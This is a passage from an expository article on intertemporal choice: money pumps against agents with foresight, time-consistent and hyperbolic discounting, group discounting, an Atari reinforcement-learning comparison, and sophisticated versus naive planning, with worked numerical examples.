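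### Pumps that survive foresight

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent who knows every offer in advance can turn one down and stop the cyclic pump. Schick writes that such an agent "need not act as if he wore blinders", a line that Rabinowicz quotes in *Money Pump with Foresight*.

Backward induction shows where he would stop. Suppose, for simplicity, that the dean charges only for the last swap. If the academic reached the third offer holding B, he would pay to get A back. He therefore knows at the second offer that taking B means ending up with A less 20 dollars. He prefers C to that, so he would keep C. At the first offer, he can therefore expect to keep C if he takes it, and he prefers C to A, so he accepts. He makes only that trade and pays nothing.

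Edward McClennen accepted in 1990 that foresight stops the pump in this way, and Rabinowicz agreed in 1995. In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that foresight does not stop. Over three rounds, a persistent exploiter repeats an offer if the agent refuses it and otherwise moves on to the next offer in the cycle: A for C, C for B, then B for A with a small payment.

In the last round the agent accepts any swap offered, because it prefers the new option and has no later choices to consider. In the second round, an agent holding C can accept B and then buy back A, or refuse and get B in the last round. It accepts because it prefers A, even after the payment, to B. An agent that refused in the first round and still holds A can accept C now and get B in the last round, or wait and end with C. It accepts because it prefers B to C. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A less the payment,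 and refusing leads to B. The agent accepts, makes all three trades, and pays to end up with the option it had at the start. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, observes that backward induction protects an agent with cyclic preferences from the standard pump but makes it lose money in this one.

This argument depends on what the agent would do after a mistake. According to backward induction, refusing the first offer is irrational, but the agent still has to predict what it would do if it refused. In 1987, the game theorist Ken Binmore objected to assuming that players who have just acted irrationally will act rationally from then on. An agent that expected one bad choice to lead to others might make different predictions about the later rounds, and this could change which option it prefers in the first round.

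Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by putting the payment first. In terms of the three contracts, the academic holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one. The first is to keep A for a payment of 20 dollars. The second is to exchange A for B at no charge, and the third is to exchange A for C at no charge. Working backwards:

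1. At the third offer, he can take C or keep A. He prefers C, so he would take it.
2. At the second offer, he can take B or refuse and end up with C. He prefers B, so he would take it.
3. At the first offer, he can pay 20 dollars for A or refuse and end up with B. He prefers A to B by more than 20 dollars, so he pays.

The academic pays for the contract he already holds, although he could have kept it for free by refusing three times. This time the argument doesn't assume that he would stay rational after a mistake, because at each point backward induction selects a choice that ends the offers.

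The proof is by contradiction. If it were rational to refuse the first offer, he would reach the second without having made a mistake, so he would still be rational there. If it were rational to refuse the second offer as well, he would reach the third rationally and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational. He would therefore take B at the second offer, and since he prefers A less 20 dollars to B, refusing the first offer is irrational. The only assumption about his later conduct is that he stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points he can reach without making a mistake.

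The second voucher pump has the same feature. The agent has no further choices after paying the 0.4 or after accepting the swap on day 10. If it were rational to refuse to pay on day 0, an agent that refused would still be rational on day 10 and would swap. It would then have a prospect worth 5.25 on day 0, instead of 6.6.

With a long enough list of offers, an agent with cyclic preferences can lose any amount, whereas the voucher agent's loss is limited to 2.1 units. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a list that starts with A at just over a million dollars, followed by B for one cent less, then C for one cent less again, and so on round the cycle down to C for one cent. They assume that the agent would pay an extra cent for whichever of two neighbouring options it prefers, whatever their prices. The agent therefore prefers each offer to the next, so if it reasons backwards, it takes the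 first and pays over a million dollars for A, which it already owned.

Rabinowicz thinks a resolute agent would escape these money pumps, and he doubts that being exploited by them is enough to show that a preference is irrational.

### When news causes the reversal

A preference can also reverse when an agent learns something. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) apply the idea of paying to avoid a later choice to people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Suppose someone will draw one ball from each of two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the proportion in the second is unknown. An ambiguity-averse woman would rather have a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the ball from the first urn is red than one that pays the same if the ball from the second urn is red. She also prefers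 the first urn for a bet on black.

Before she has to settle on a ticket, she will learn whether the two balls are the same colour, but not which colour they are. If they match, the two tickets on red win or lose together, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. The same is true of the two tickets on black.

If the balls differ, exactly one of the tickets on red will win. If she then thinks that red from the second urn is at least as good a bet as red from the first, she loses her initial preference for the first urn on red whichever piece of news she gets. If she still prefers red from the first urn, she must now prefer to bet on black from the second urn rather than the first, because when the balls differ, red from the first means black from the second. She then loses her initial preference for the first urn on black whichever piece of news she gets.

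The rest follows the second voucher pump. If the reversal concerns red, she holds the ticket on the first urn, with a small charge attached. The charge is too small to change her present preference for that ticket, but large enough that she will prefer the other one after either piece of news. She knows that she will hear the news, then have the chance to swap tickets, and that she will swap whatever she hears. She therefore accepts an offer to avoid both the news and the choice for a further small payment, and keeps a ticket that she could have kept without that payment.

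News does not usually work like this. Strack and Taubinsky's snackers would have been happy from the start with a plan that included a choice for each piece of news. The ambiguity-averse woman would like to plan to keep her ticket whatever she hears, but any news would lead her to abandon that plan.

The argument assumes that once the agent has learned something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that are still possible. Elga and Gustafsson defend this with a lottery over the numbers from 1 to 500. If you know that the winning number is 5 or 18, what your ticket would have paid on the other 498 numbers should no longer matter. Like the pump with the upfront payment, their argument requires the agent to choose rationally only at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. An earlier result by Teddy Seidenfeld, from 1988, needed a stronger form of backward induction.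 In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein claimed that sophisticated choice keeps ambiguity-averse agents from choosing plans that turn out worse whatever happens.

Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for myopic and naive agents, which resembles the first voucher pump. The agent starts with a slightly improved ticket on the second urn, trades it for the ticket on the first, and after the news trades that for an ordinary ticket on the second.

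### Which shifts leave an agent exposed

An agent that does not discount by a constant proportion per day may still give a seller no reversal to exploit, as with the agent that counts its birthday double. Ahmed claims that such agents are exploitable only if they satisfy time invariance, and he gives an example of a safe agent that violates it. At the start, this agent values a reward a third less if it moves from day 1 to day 2, but only a tenth less if it moves from day 8 to day 9, so its preferences are not stationary. However, it becomes more patient over time at exactly the rate needed to keep its ranking of any two dated rewards the same.

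In the voucher case, such an agent values S at about 0.73 and L at about 0.83 on day 0. On day 10 it values them at 8 and about 9.2. It prefers L on both days, so the seller can't charge it for switching back to S or for protection against switching.

Even an agent that satisfies time invariance may be hard to exploit in practice. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, notes that the exploiter has to know that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices. He compares two people who weight rewards over three successive periods. One uses weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each half the one before, and the other uses 1, 0.5 and 0.24. If the periods are long enough, the second person may die before the difference shows, and even in a longer life, nobody may happen to offer a bet that exploits it.

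The second person can be exploited only with a narrow range of offers, because their preference reverses only if the smaller reward is between 48 and 50 per cent of the larger. For example, one period before a reward of 49 is due, this person values it at 24.5 and a reward of 100 a period later at 24, and so prefers the smaller one. When the smaller one falls due, the values are 49 and 50, and the person prefers the larger. The voucher agent's preference reverses for any smaller reward worth between 70 and 100 per cent of one a day later, so a seller could find a suitable pair with very little knowledge of the agent's preferences.

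## The view that preferences should agree across time

Both voucher pumps work because the agent's preferences change between day 0 and day 10, and neither foresight nor resolution removes that change. If its preferences agreed on both days, the agent would need neither foresight nor resolution, because whenever it reconsidered the plan it had chosen as best on day 0, the rest of that plan would still be best.

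The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, make this argument precise. They state that an agent with time-consistent preferences gets the same value whether it sticks to its first plan, chooses again at every step, or reasons backwards from predictions of its later choices. Such an agent has no reason to buy a stamp, a rope or the withdrawal of an offer, because it has no later change of preference to guard against. The argument is strongest when somebody can set the preferences, such as the designer of a computer program or the founders of a pension fund. It is weaker for individuals, who have less control over how impatient they are.

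### Which weights are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that receives a reward at each of a series of dates, multiplies each reward by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights may change from one evaluation date to the next. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at evaluation date k, to a reward that arrives on date t. The agent is time consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

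dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

By date k, the agent may have scaled all the remaining weights up or down, but only by the same factor. This applies the earlier rule about utilities (a positive multiple plus a constant) to sums of rewards, with the rewards already received as the constant.

1. Suppose the weights at date k are a rescaling of the first date's weights. Then the value of every remaining plan at date k is αₖ times its value by the first date's weights, so the plans keep their order.
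2. Suppose the agent is time consistent. Offer it a choice between a reward r on date t and a reward r′ on date t′, with sizes that make it indifferent by its first set of weights: d₁(t) × r = d₁(t′) × r′. If it preferred r at date k, a tiny increase in r′ would produce a pair that it ranks one way at the first date and the other way at date k. It must therefore be indifferent at date k too, so the ratio of the two weights is the same at both evaluation dates. Since this holds for every pair of dates, a single factor relates the two sets of weights.

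To derive Strotz's result, suppose that a weight depends only on the delay, which amounts to Halevy's time invariance. The agent at date 2 then gives date t+1 the weight that it gave date t at date 1, so d₂(t+1) = d₁(t). By the theorem, d₂(t+1) also equals α₂ × d₁(t+1). Therefore d₁(t+1) = d₁(t)/α₂, and each weight is the same fraction of the one before. Economists call this geometric discounting, in which the weight on a delay of t is γᵗ for some fixed γ. Samuelson's e^(−πt) is the continuous version, usually known as exponential discounting.

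The best-known function that fails this test is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward delayed by t a weight of 1/(1+κt), where κ sets how steeply the weights fall at first. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculate in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with κ = 1, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces the remaining value by only an eleventh. An agent that applies this function afresh each day prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow. If the same choice is a year away, it prefers to wait the extra day for $1.10, but when the year is up it takes the $1.

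### A reward that is always one step away

An inconsistent agent can do much worse than lose 10 cents. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that cares equally about rewards at the present step and the next, and not at all about later ones. At each step it can take a reward, which ends its opportunities, or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

At the first step the agent sees 1/2 now and 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to take the 2/3. At the second step it also sees 3/4 one step ahead, so it waits again. It keeps putting off collecting a reward until the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent that multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay initially values the second, third and fourth rewards at 0.60, about 0.61 and 0.58. It therefore plans to take the third reward, and it follows that plan.

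Designers often give game-playing programs a fixed look-ahead of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because few strategic games repeatedly offer a slightly better reward just after the current one.

A designer might still worry that a tiny inconsistency, such as a rounding error in geometric weights, could have the same effect. Lattimore and Hutter give a bound that rules this out. They measure the agent's loss by its first set of weights, as the value of the best plan at the outset minus the value of what the agent gets by choosing afresh at each step. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights at evaluation dates j and k, added up over all delivery dates from the later of the two onwards. Then

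loss ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T−1, T),

where T is a date by which the best plan has at most ε of its value still to come.

For example, suppose the weights change by a total of 0.001 between each date and the next, and T is 100. The 99 successive differences add up to 0.099, and D(1, 100) cannot exceed that sum. The loss is therefore less than 0.2 plus ε, or roughly a fifth of one full reward at full weight. The same reasoning applies to a geometric agent that ignores everything beyond a distant cut-off. It gives no useful limit on the loss for the agent with the two-step horizon, because that agent's weights change by a whole unit at every step.

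The bound is a sum, so small differences can add up over a long life. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the bound could not be much tighter. Their 2011 paper omits the proof of the bound itself for lack of space.

### Keeping the weights on their dates

A consistent agent need not discount geometrically. Under the theorem, an agent can start with any weights, provided that it attaches them to calendar dates and keeps using the same list. Every αₖ is then 1. Lattimore and Hutter add that, apart from rescaling, every consistent family of weights has this form.

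Even an agent with a two-step horizon becomes consistent if it cares about steps 1 and 2 in particular, instead of "this step and the next". It waits once and takes 2/3 at the second step. After that it doesn't care what happens to it, so preferences can be consistent without being sensible.

A less extreme example shows how the weights have to change. An agent weights units received after t days by the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ, and chooses between 3 units on day 2 and 4 units on day 3. On day 0 the delays are two and three days, with weights of 0.53 and 0.427, so the agent prefers the 4 units.

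| Evaluation date and mix | 3 units on day 2 | 4 units on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, equal mix | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Day 2, equal mix again | 3 | 2.8 |
| Day 2, mix of 0.76 and 0.24 | 3 | 3.22 |

If the agent goes back to an equal mix on day 2, it gives a one-day delay a weight of 0.7 and changes its mind. To avoid this, it has to change the mix. On day 0, the patient and impatient halves contributed to the weight on day 2 in the ratio 0.81 to 0.25, or 76 and 24 per cent of the total. An agent that starts day 2 with these shares gives a one-day delay a weight of 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.81. This is the ratio of the weights it gave to day 3 and day 2 on day 0, so it still prefers the 4 units.

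### Learning about an unknown risk

The mix could represent a belief about risk. In the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said (2018) explains how a chance of survival works as a discount. If a reward has only a 60 per cent chance of still being there after a wait, the offer is worth 60 per cent of the reward. A reward that faces the same known risk every day therefore gets geometric weights.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a recipient who doesn't know the risk. Suppose that rewards disappear at a constant rate λ, and that the recipient's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean m. For a known rate, the chance that the reward survives until time t is e^(−λt). Averaged over the possible rates, the chance is

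∫ e^(−λt) × (1/m) e^(−λ/m) dλ = 1/(1 + mt),

where the integral runs over all positive rates. This is the hyperbolic function with κ = m. The effective discount rate falls with delay because a reward that lasts a long time was probably never in much danger.

In the example with two payments, a payment survives each day with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and on day 0 the agent thinks these two rates equally likely. If the payments are still available on day 2, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises the probability of the safer rate from 0.5 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.76. The agent ought to hold this updated belief after two days without a loss, and an agent that returns to equal probabilities ignores that evidence. On this reading, the repair corrects a mistake in reasoning and does not change the agent's tastes.

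Unknown risk can therefore explain why someone's weights decline hyperbolically on a single day, but it does not explain the usual change of mind. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite change. In their example, a person decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, and is then tempted to postpone it as 1 April approaches. If something such as a repeal of the tax might have spared her the task but has not, she should now think it less likely to happen. She should therefore discount the future less than before and be even more determined not to postpone.

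Whether the agent's ranking changes depends on the kind of risk. If a single event would cancel both payments, updating leaves the ranking unchanged, as in the last row of the table. Now suppose that each payment faces its own separate risk, at the same unknown rate, and that the later payment is 3.6 units. On day 0 the agent prefers the earlier payment, by 1.59 to 1.54. If both payments are still available on day 2, it has two pieces of evidence that the rate is low instead of one. The probability of the safer rate rises to 0.91, and the agent now prefers to wait, by 3.11 to 3. This is the shift towards patience that Dasgupta and Maskin describe, but it is consistent, because on day 0 the agent would have approved of a plan to wait if both payments lasted until day 2.

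Dasgupta and Maskin trace the usual reversal to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a distant blackberry bush, whose fruit makes a bigger meal but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early. At first the blackberries are the better prospect, partly because of the chance of a big early meal. As time passes and neither crop ripens, the chance of an early meal shrinks for both bushes, and the blackberries lose more value because they are the bigger meal. Eventually the raspberries become the better prospect and the bird switches.

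The bird gains by switching, so its preferences need no correction. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such situations but cause mistakes when the timing of rewards is unusual. Removing every reversal would sometimes remove a sound response to the passage of time.

### A group of two

The same mix describes the earlier group of two, whose members multiply by 0.9 and 0.5 for each day of delay. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv have shown that if the members of a group like this share a stream of consumption and the group respects their unanimous preferences, then either one member dictates or the group is time inconsistent.

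Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group keeps to its plans without time invariance, as the earlier group did, by multiplying each member's influence by that member's discount factor every period and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. After two days, equal influence becomes 0.76 and 0.24, the same numbers that Bayes' rule gives.

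Under the rule, the patient member gains influence every day. By day 10 he has 99.7 per cent of it, and the impatient member might reasonably complain that she no longer has a say.

Millner and Heal show that the same choices follow from constant influence if each member's welfare covers a whole life and not just the future. Measured from day 0, an extra unit of utility on day 10 adds about 0.35 to the patient member's lifetime total and about 0.001 to the impatient member's. On this account, the impatient member keeps her full influence but gives day 10 little weight in her own life. Nobody could tell which account is right by watching the members choose, because each member ranks future plans the same way on both. Millner and Heal conclude that a group's choice between time consistency and time invariance is an ethical one. They think time invariance is often the worse option for a group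 that decides about its own future.

Groups may also arrive at the rule without deliberately adopting it. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* models people who pool their capital, differ in patience, and divide what they produce efficiently, so that nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. Their influence on the division then changes over time by the same formula. Under an efficient bargain made at the start, impatient members take relatively more early on and patient members take relatively more later. A group that returned to equal influence each day would be reopening that bargain.

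### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues tested the same rule in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They compared programs on 50 Atari 2600 video games, starting from a method that William Fedus and colleagues introduced in 2019. In that method, the program makes ten estimates of each action's value, one for each of ten geometric discount factors, and mixes them in proportions that approximate hyperbolic discounting.

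Fedus's agent uses the same proportions at every step, so it resets its mix like the agent in the second row of the table of payments. The time-consistent agent multiplies each proportion by its discount factor at every step and then rescales the proportions. As a game goes on, it relies more on its far-sighted estimates. It also receives the time step as an input, because its best action in a given situation may depend on how long it has been playing.

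| Agent compared with the time-consistent one | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Its median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix, does not see the time | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed mix, sees the time | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten estimates, acts only on the most patient | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One geometric discount factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The most informative comparison is with a fixed-mix agent that also sees the time, because the two agents differ only in how they mix their estimates. The median advantage over that agent is less than half the median advantage over the original method, so much of the gain over the original method may come from seeing the time. The remaining advantage is probably not luck, because if the two agents were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a given agent would win 33 or more games about once in 60 tries.

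The evidence is still limited. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and left out five especially hard games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*. They scored the agents on clipped rewards, which cap the size of any single gain, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more points in the game.

The time-consistent agent might instead win because it grows more patient as it plays, not because it keeps to its plans. Patience helps if the scores are undiscounted totals, as is usual. The agent that always acts on its most patient estimate is a partial check on this explanation. It does worse in 36 games, but it has no access to the time.

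### The choice of a starting date

A video game has an obvious first step at which to fix the weights. For most agents, the choice of starting date looks arbitrary, yet it can determine what they do. An agent that fixes the equal mix of 0.9 and 0.5 on day 0 and updates it will prefer 4 units on day 3 to 3 units on day 2. If it fixes the same mix on day 2, it will prefer the 3 units. Either way, it is consistent from its starting date onwards, so requiring consistency does not settle which payment it should take.

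The voucher agent could repair its preferences by keeping the weights it had on day 0, which were 1 for that day and 0.7 for every later day. It would then keep L on day 10 and refuse the seller's offer. But on day 0 it would give up 30 per cent of a reward to avoid waiting until day 1, while from day 1 onwards it would give up nothing to avoid waiting for years. The only explanation for this difference is that the agent fixed its weights on day 0.

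Lattimore and Hutter defend weights that depend on an agent's age by noting that people tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. This makes such preferences less strange, but it doesn't justify any particular schedule of weights. For a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 that keeps its original weights, a day's delay reduces a reward's value by half on day 0 and by an eleventh on day 9, whatever has happened to the agent in between.

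A better reply is available when the weights represent something other than taste. If they represent an unknown risk, the starting date is the day the agent began to collect evidence, and the relevant fact on day 2 is that the payments have survived for two days. For a new payment that faces an unrelated risk, the agent can start again with an equal mix without inconsistency. In a household or partnership, the starting date is the day the members began to share their resources. This reply is weaker for a country, because its members are replaced over time, and Millner and Heal allow that time invariance may better describe decisions by successive generations.

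Geometric discounting avoids the problem because moving the starting date only multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number. Anyone who insists that preferences agree over time and that only delays should matter must discount geometrically or not at all. The drawback is that the same rate applies at every distance. An agent that halves the value of a reward for a one-day delay must value a reward 30 days away at less than a billionth of its size. If the rate is low enough to leave some weight on the distant future, the agent has almost no reason to prefer a reward today to the same reward tomorrow.

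The voucher agent's impatience may simply be a liking for what it can have today, rather than a belief about risk or the result of a bargain. If so, the agent can become consistent only by losing that liking after the first day or by spreading it evenly over all delays, and either way it would no longer want what it wants now.

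## The case for sophisticated choice

An agent that cannot change its preferences, or does not want to, can still plan around them. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning, and Robert Pollak took it up in 1968. As Lotito recounts, Hammond extended it beyond consumers in 1976 and named it sophisticated choice. Hammond set aside whether tastes change by themselves or because of what the agent does, since a reversal causes the same problem either way.

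The argument for sophisticated choice is about what the agent can choose. On day 0 the voucher agent can take L, but it can't yet decide what to do on day 10, only predict that it will swap. So "take L and keep it" is not an option on day 0, just as a route over a closed bridge is not an option for a driver.

An agent can predict a later preference without sharing it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) illustrates this with an agent that magnifies any immediate cost. Suppose it doubles such costs, and a task costs 1 today or 1.5 tomorrow. The agent knows that the task will feel like 3 tomorrow, but today it compares 2 for doing the task now with 1.5 for doing it tomorrow, so it waits.

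### A game between selves

Economists often treat the agent at each date as a separate player, or self, in a game. Each self chooses only on its own date but cares about everything that follows. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take 4 units on date 1 and stop, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 units on date 2, or 1 unit on date 2 and 3 more on date 3. The date-1 self weights rewards on the three dates by 2, 1 and 2. The date-2 self weights rewards on the last two dates by 3 and 1.

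| Path | Rewards on dates 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the date-1 self | Value to the date-2 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice to make |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then take 1 and wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The date-1 self likes the last path best, but the date-2 self would not complete it. Because continuing would lead to a path worth 5, the sophisticated agent stops and gets 8. A naive agent continues in the hope of 9 and ends up with 5.

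A plan is an equilibrium between selves if no self could do better, by its own preferences, by changing its own choice alone. Write Vₜ(π, h) for the value that the self at date t gives to plan π after a history h. The plan π* is an equilibrium if

Vₜ(π*, h) ≥ Vₜ(π′, h)

for every date t, every history h up to that date, and every plan π′ that differs from π* only in the choice at date t. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. The condition covers every history, including those that the plan itself would never produce.

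The definition needs adjusting when time is continuous. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, explain that changing an action at a single instant does not affect the outcome, so every plan would pass the test. Economists and mathematicians therefore let each self control a short period of length ε. They divide that self's gain from deviating by ε, and require that this rate of gain not be positive as ε shrinks to zero.

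Backward induction always finds an equilibrium if the problem has a last date and finitely many options. It can't be used on an endless problem, because there is no last choice to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value each self gives to everything after a given date shrinks toward zero as that date gets later.

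1. For each date T, cancel all rewards after T. Backward induction finds an equilibrium for this shortened problem.
2. The agent has finitely many actions on the first date, so infinitely many of these equilibria agree about what to do then. Infinitely many of those also agree about the second date, and so on. Together, these shared choices make up a plan for the endless problem.
3. Suppose that some self could gain by deviating from this plan. Rewards after a distant enough date are worth less to it than that gain, so the same deviation would also pay in a long enough shortened problem. But the plan matches an equilibrium of such a problem for as long as the rewards matter, so no such deviation can exist.

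### Several equilibria, and ties

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be more. Lattimore and Hutter return to the agent that cares only about the present step and the next, and can take a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. In one equilibrium, it would take the reward at any odd step and wait at any even step. At an odd step, it knows that it would wait at the next step and that any later reward is beyond its horizon, so it takes the current reward. At an even step, it expects to take a slightly larger reward at the next step, so it waits. The other equilibrium reverses odd and even. The agent collects 1/2 at the first step in the first equilibrium and 2/3 at the second step in the other.

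Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent can choose between the two equilibria at the outset and should prefer the one that pays 2/3. But at the second step, by the same reasoning, it could switch to the other equilibrium and wait for 3/4. If it reconsidered at every step, it would never collect anything. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes endless procrastination of this kind. He notes that the usual definition rules it out by requiring the agent to hold the same belief about a given later date whenever it considers that date. An agent can have foresight without meeting this requirement.

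A last date would determine the agent's first choice, but that choice would depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even, although the agent cares about nothing beyond the next step. If the rewards stopped after 100 steps, backward induction would have the agent take a reward only at even steps, so it would collect 2/3. If they stopped after 101, it would take 1/2 immediately. Sarver finds a similar alternation in tasks with a deadline and calls it "a bit strange and potentially unrealistic". He reports that a 2009 model by Carroll and colleagues, which adds uncertainty and removes the deadline, predicts the more intuitive behaviour of following a fixed threshold.

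Ties cause a different problem. If the final reward in the table above is raised from 3 units to 6, the date-2 self values both of its options at 9, but the date-1 self values them at 5 and 15. Whether the date-1 self should stop for 8 depends on which option the date-2 self will pick, even though the date-2 self is indifferent between them.

Modellers usually pick a rule for breaking ties. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), assume that a person who is indifferent between acting and waiting acts, while *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) assumes that the person waits. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that exact ties arise only for special values, so the rule rarely matters in their model. Lattimore and Hutter take the problem more seriously and count it as another reason to give an agent consistent preferences.

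### What precommitment is worth

A sophisticated agent has a reason to buy a restraint when, by its present preferences, the best plan it could bind itself to is better than the plan it would otherwise follow. It will pay at most the difference in value between the two plans, which is 1.4 units for the voucher agent buying a stamp on day 0. If the fee came out of the payment on day 11 instead, the agent would accept any fee f below 2 units, because 0.7 × (10 − f) would still be more than 5.6.

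In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the date-1 self would gain 9 − 8 = 1 by binding its later self to wait. Because it counts a date-1 reward double, it would give up at most half a unit on that date to do so. The 5 that a naive agent ends up with doesn't affect this calculation, because a sophisticated agent that couldn't bind itself would stop and take 8. An agent with a good fallback would therefore give up little to bind its later self, even if it expects that self to behave badly when unbound.

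A restraint must also cost at least as much to escape as the agent would gain by giving in. On day 10 the voucher agent prefers S to L by 1 unit. If the issuer would remove the non-exchangeable stamp for 0.5, the agent would pay for the removal and swap. A sophisticated agent would foresee this on day 0 and pay nothing for the stamp. The stamp is worth buying only if removal costs at least 1 unit, or slightly more if the agent would swap when indifferent.

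### Four films

Foresight can also leave an agent worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon to see one film on any one of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person counts today's enjoyment in full and halves the value of any later enjoyment, however long the wait. Someone who did not discount would wait for the last film.

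The naive person compares the value of each film with half the value of the best one still to come. The sophisticated person instead uses half the value of the film he would actually see if he waited, which he works out by reasoning backward from the last film.

| Week | Film now | Naive person's value of waiting | Sophisticated person's value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5, so goes | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5, so goes |
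| 2 | 5 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5, so waits | 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so goes |
| 1 | 3 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5, so waits | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so goes |

The naive person waits two weeks, wrongly believing that he will hold out for the last film, then gives in and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person knows that he would give in during week 3, so he would give in during week 2. Because he knows that too, he goes in week 1 and sees the film worth 3. If he could bind himself in week 1 to see the last film, he would give up as much as 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 units of utility to do so.

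He and Zhou warn that no common standard ranks naive and sophisticated agents, because an agent's preferences at different dates conflict. In this case, however, the preferences agree. In week 1 the sophisticated person values the film in week 3 at 4, more than the 3 he settles for, and in weeks 2 and 3 he would also rather have that film than one he has already seen.

A small bias can cause a sophisticated person a large loss if the series is long. Suppose there are 50 films, the first is worth 1, each is worth 10 per cent more than the one before, and the person takes only a tenth off later enjoyment. At every step, the next film is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the present one. The sophisticated person therefore goes in the first week and gets 1, while the naive person waits until week 49 and gets about 97. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for activities with an immediate reward, the naive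 person's greatest possible loss shrinks to zero as the bias gets smaller, but the sophisticated person's doesn't.

The result reverses if the sacrifice is immediate and the reward comes later. In a companion example, the person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report is equally useful whenever he finishes it, so only the value of the film he misses matters. In week 1 the naive person puts the report off, because half of 5 is less than 3. He makes the same mistake each week until he has to miss the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated person sees that he would put the report off in week 3, because half of 13 is less than 8. He would therefore write it in week 2, since missing a film worth 5 then is better than missing the last one, which he values at 6.5. Knowing this, he can safely wait in week 1, since 2.5 is less than 3, and he ends up missing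 only the film worth 5.

According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, foreseeing later lapses helps when it makes a lapse today look more harmful, and hurts when it makes one look less harmful. For example, a smoker who foresees that he will keep postponing his decision to quit has a reason to quit now, but someone convinced that he will eventually become addicted may see little reason to resist. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the helpful cases are probably more common, but know of no general principle that guarantees it.

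Even with immediate rewards, foresight can help when people have two tickets instead of one. Suppose three films are worth 6, 11 and 21, with later enjoyment again halved. With one ticket, the sophisticated person sees the first film and the naive person sees the second. With two tickets and at most one film a week, the sophisticated person knows that if he goes in week 1, he will use his other ticket in week 2, because 11 is more than half of 21. Viewed from week 1, that plan is worth 6 + 5.5 = 11.5, while skipping the first film and seeing the other two is worth 16. He therefore skips the first film as a precommitment and sees films worth 32 in all. The naive person goes in week 1, intending to save his other ticket for the last film, but uses it in week 2 and sees films worth only 17.

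### Partly naive agents

Many people know that they will be tempted later but underestimate how much. Sarver describes such a person with two numbers. β is the weight the person actually puts on later costs and rewards, and β̂ is the weight he expects to use at later dates. If β̂ equals β, the person is sophisticated, and if β̂ is 1, he is naive. A partly naive person has a β̂ between β and 1. He works out what a sophisticated person with weight β̂ would do from the next date on, and chooses his own best reply using β.

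Small differences in β̂ can matter in unexpected ways. In the report example, where β is 1/2, Sarver finds the following.

| Weight the person expects to use later (β̂) | Week in which he writes the report |
|---|---|
| From 1/2 up to 8/13 (about 0.615) | 2 |
| From 8/13 up to 5/8 (0.625) | 1 |
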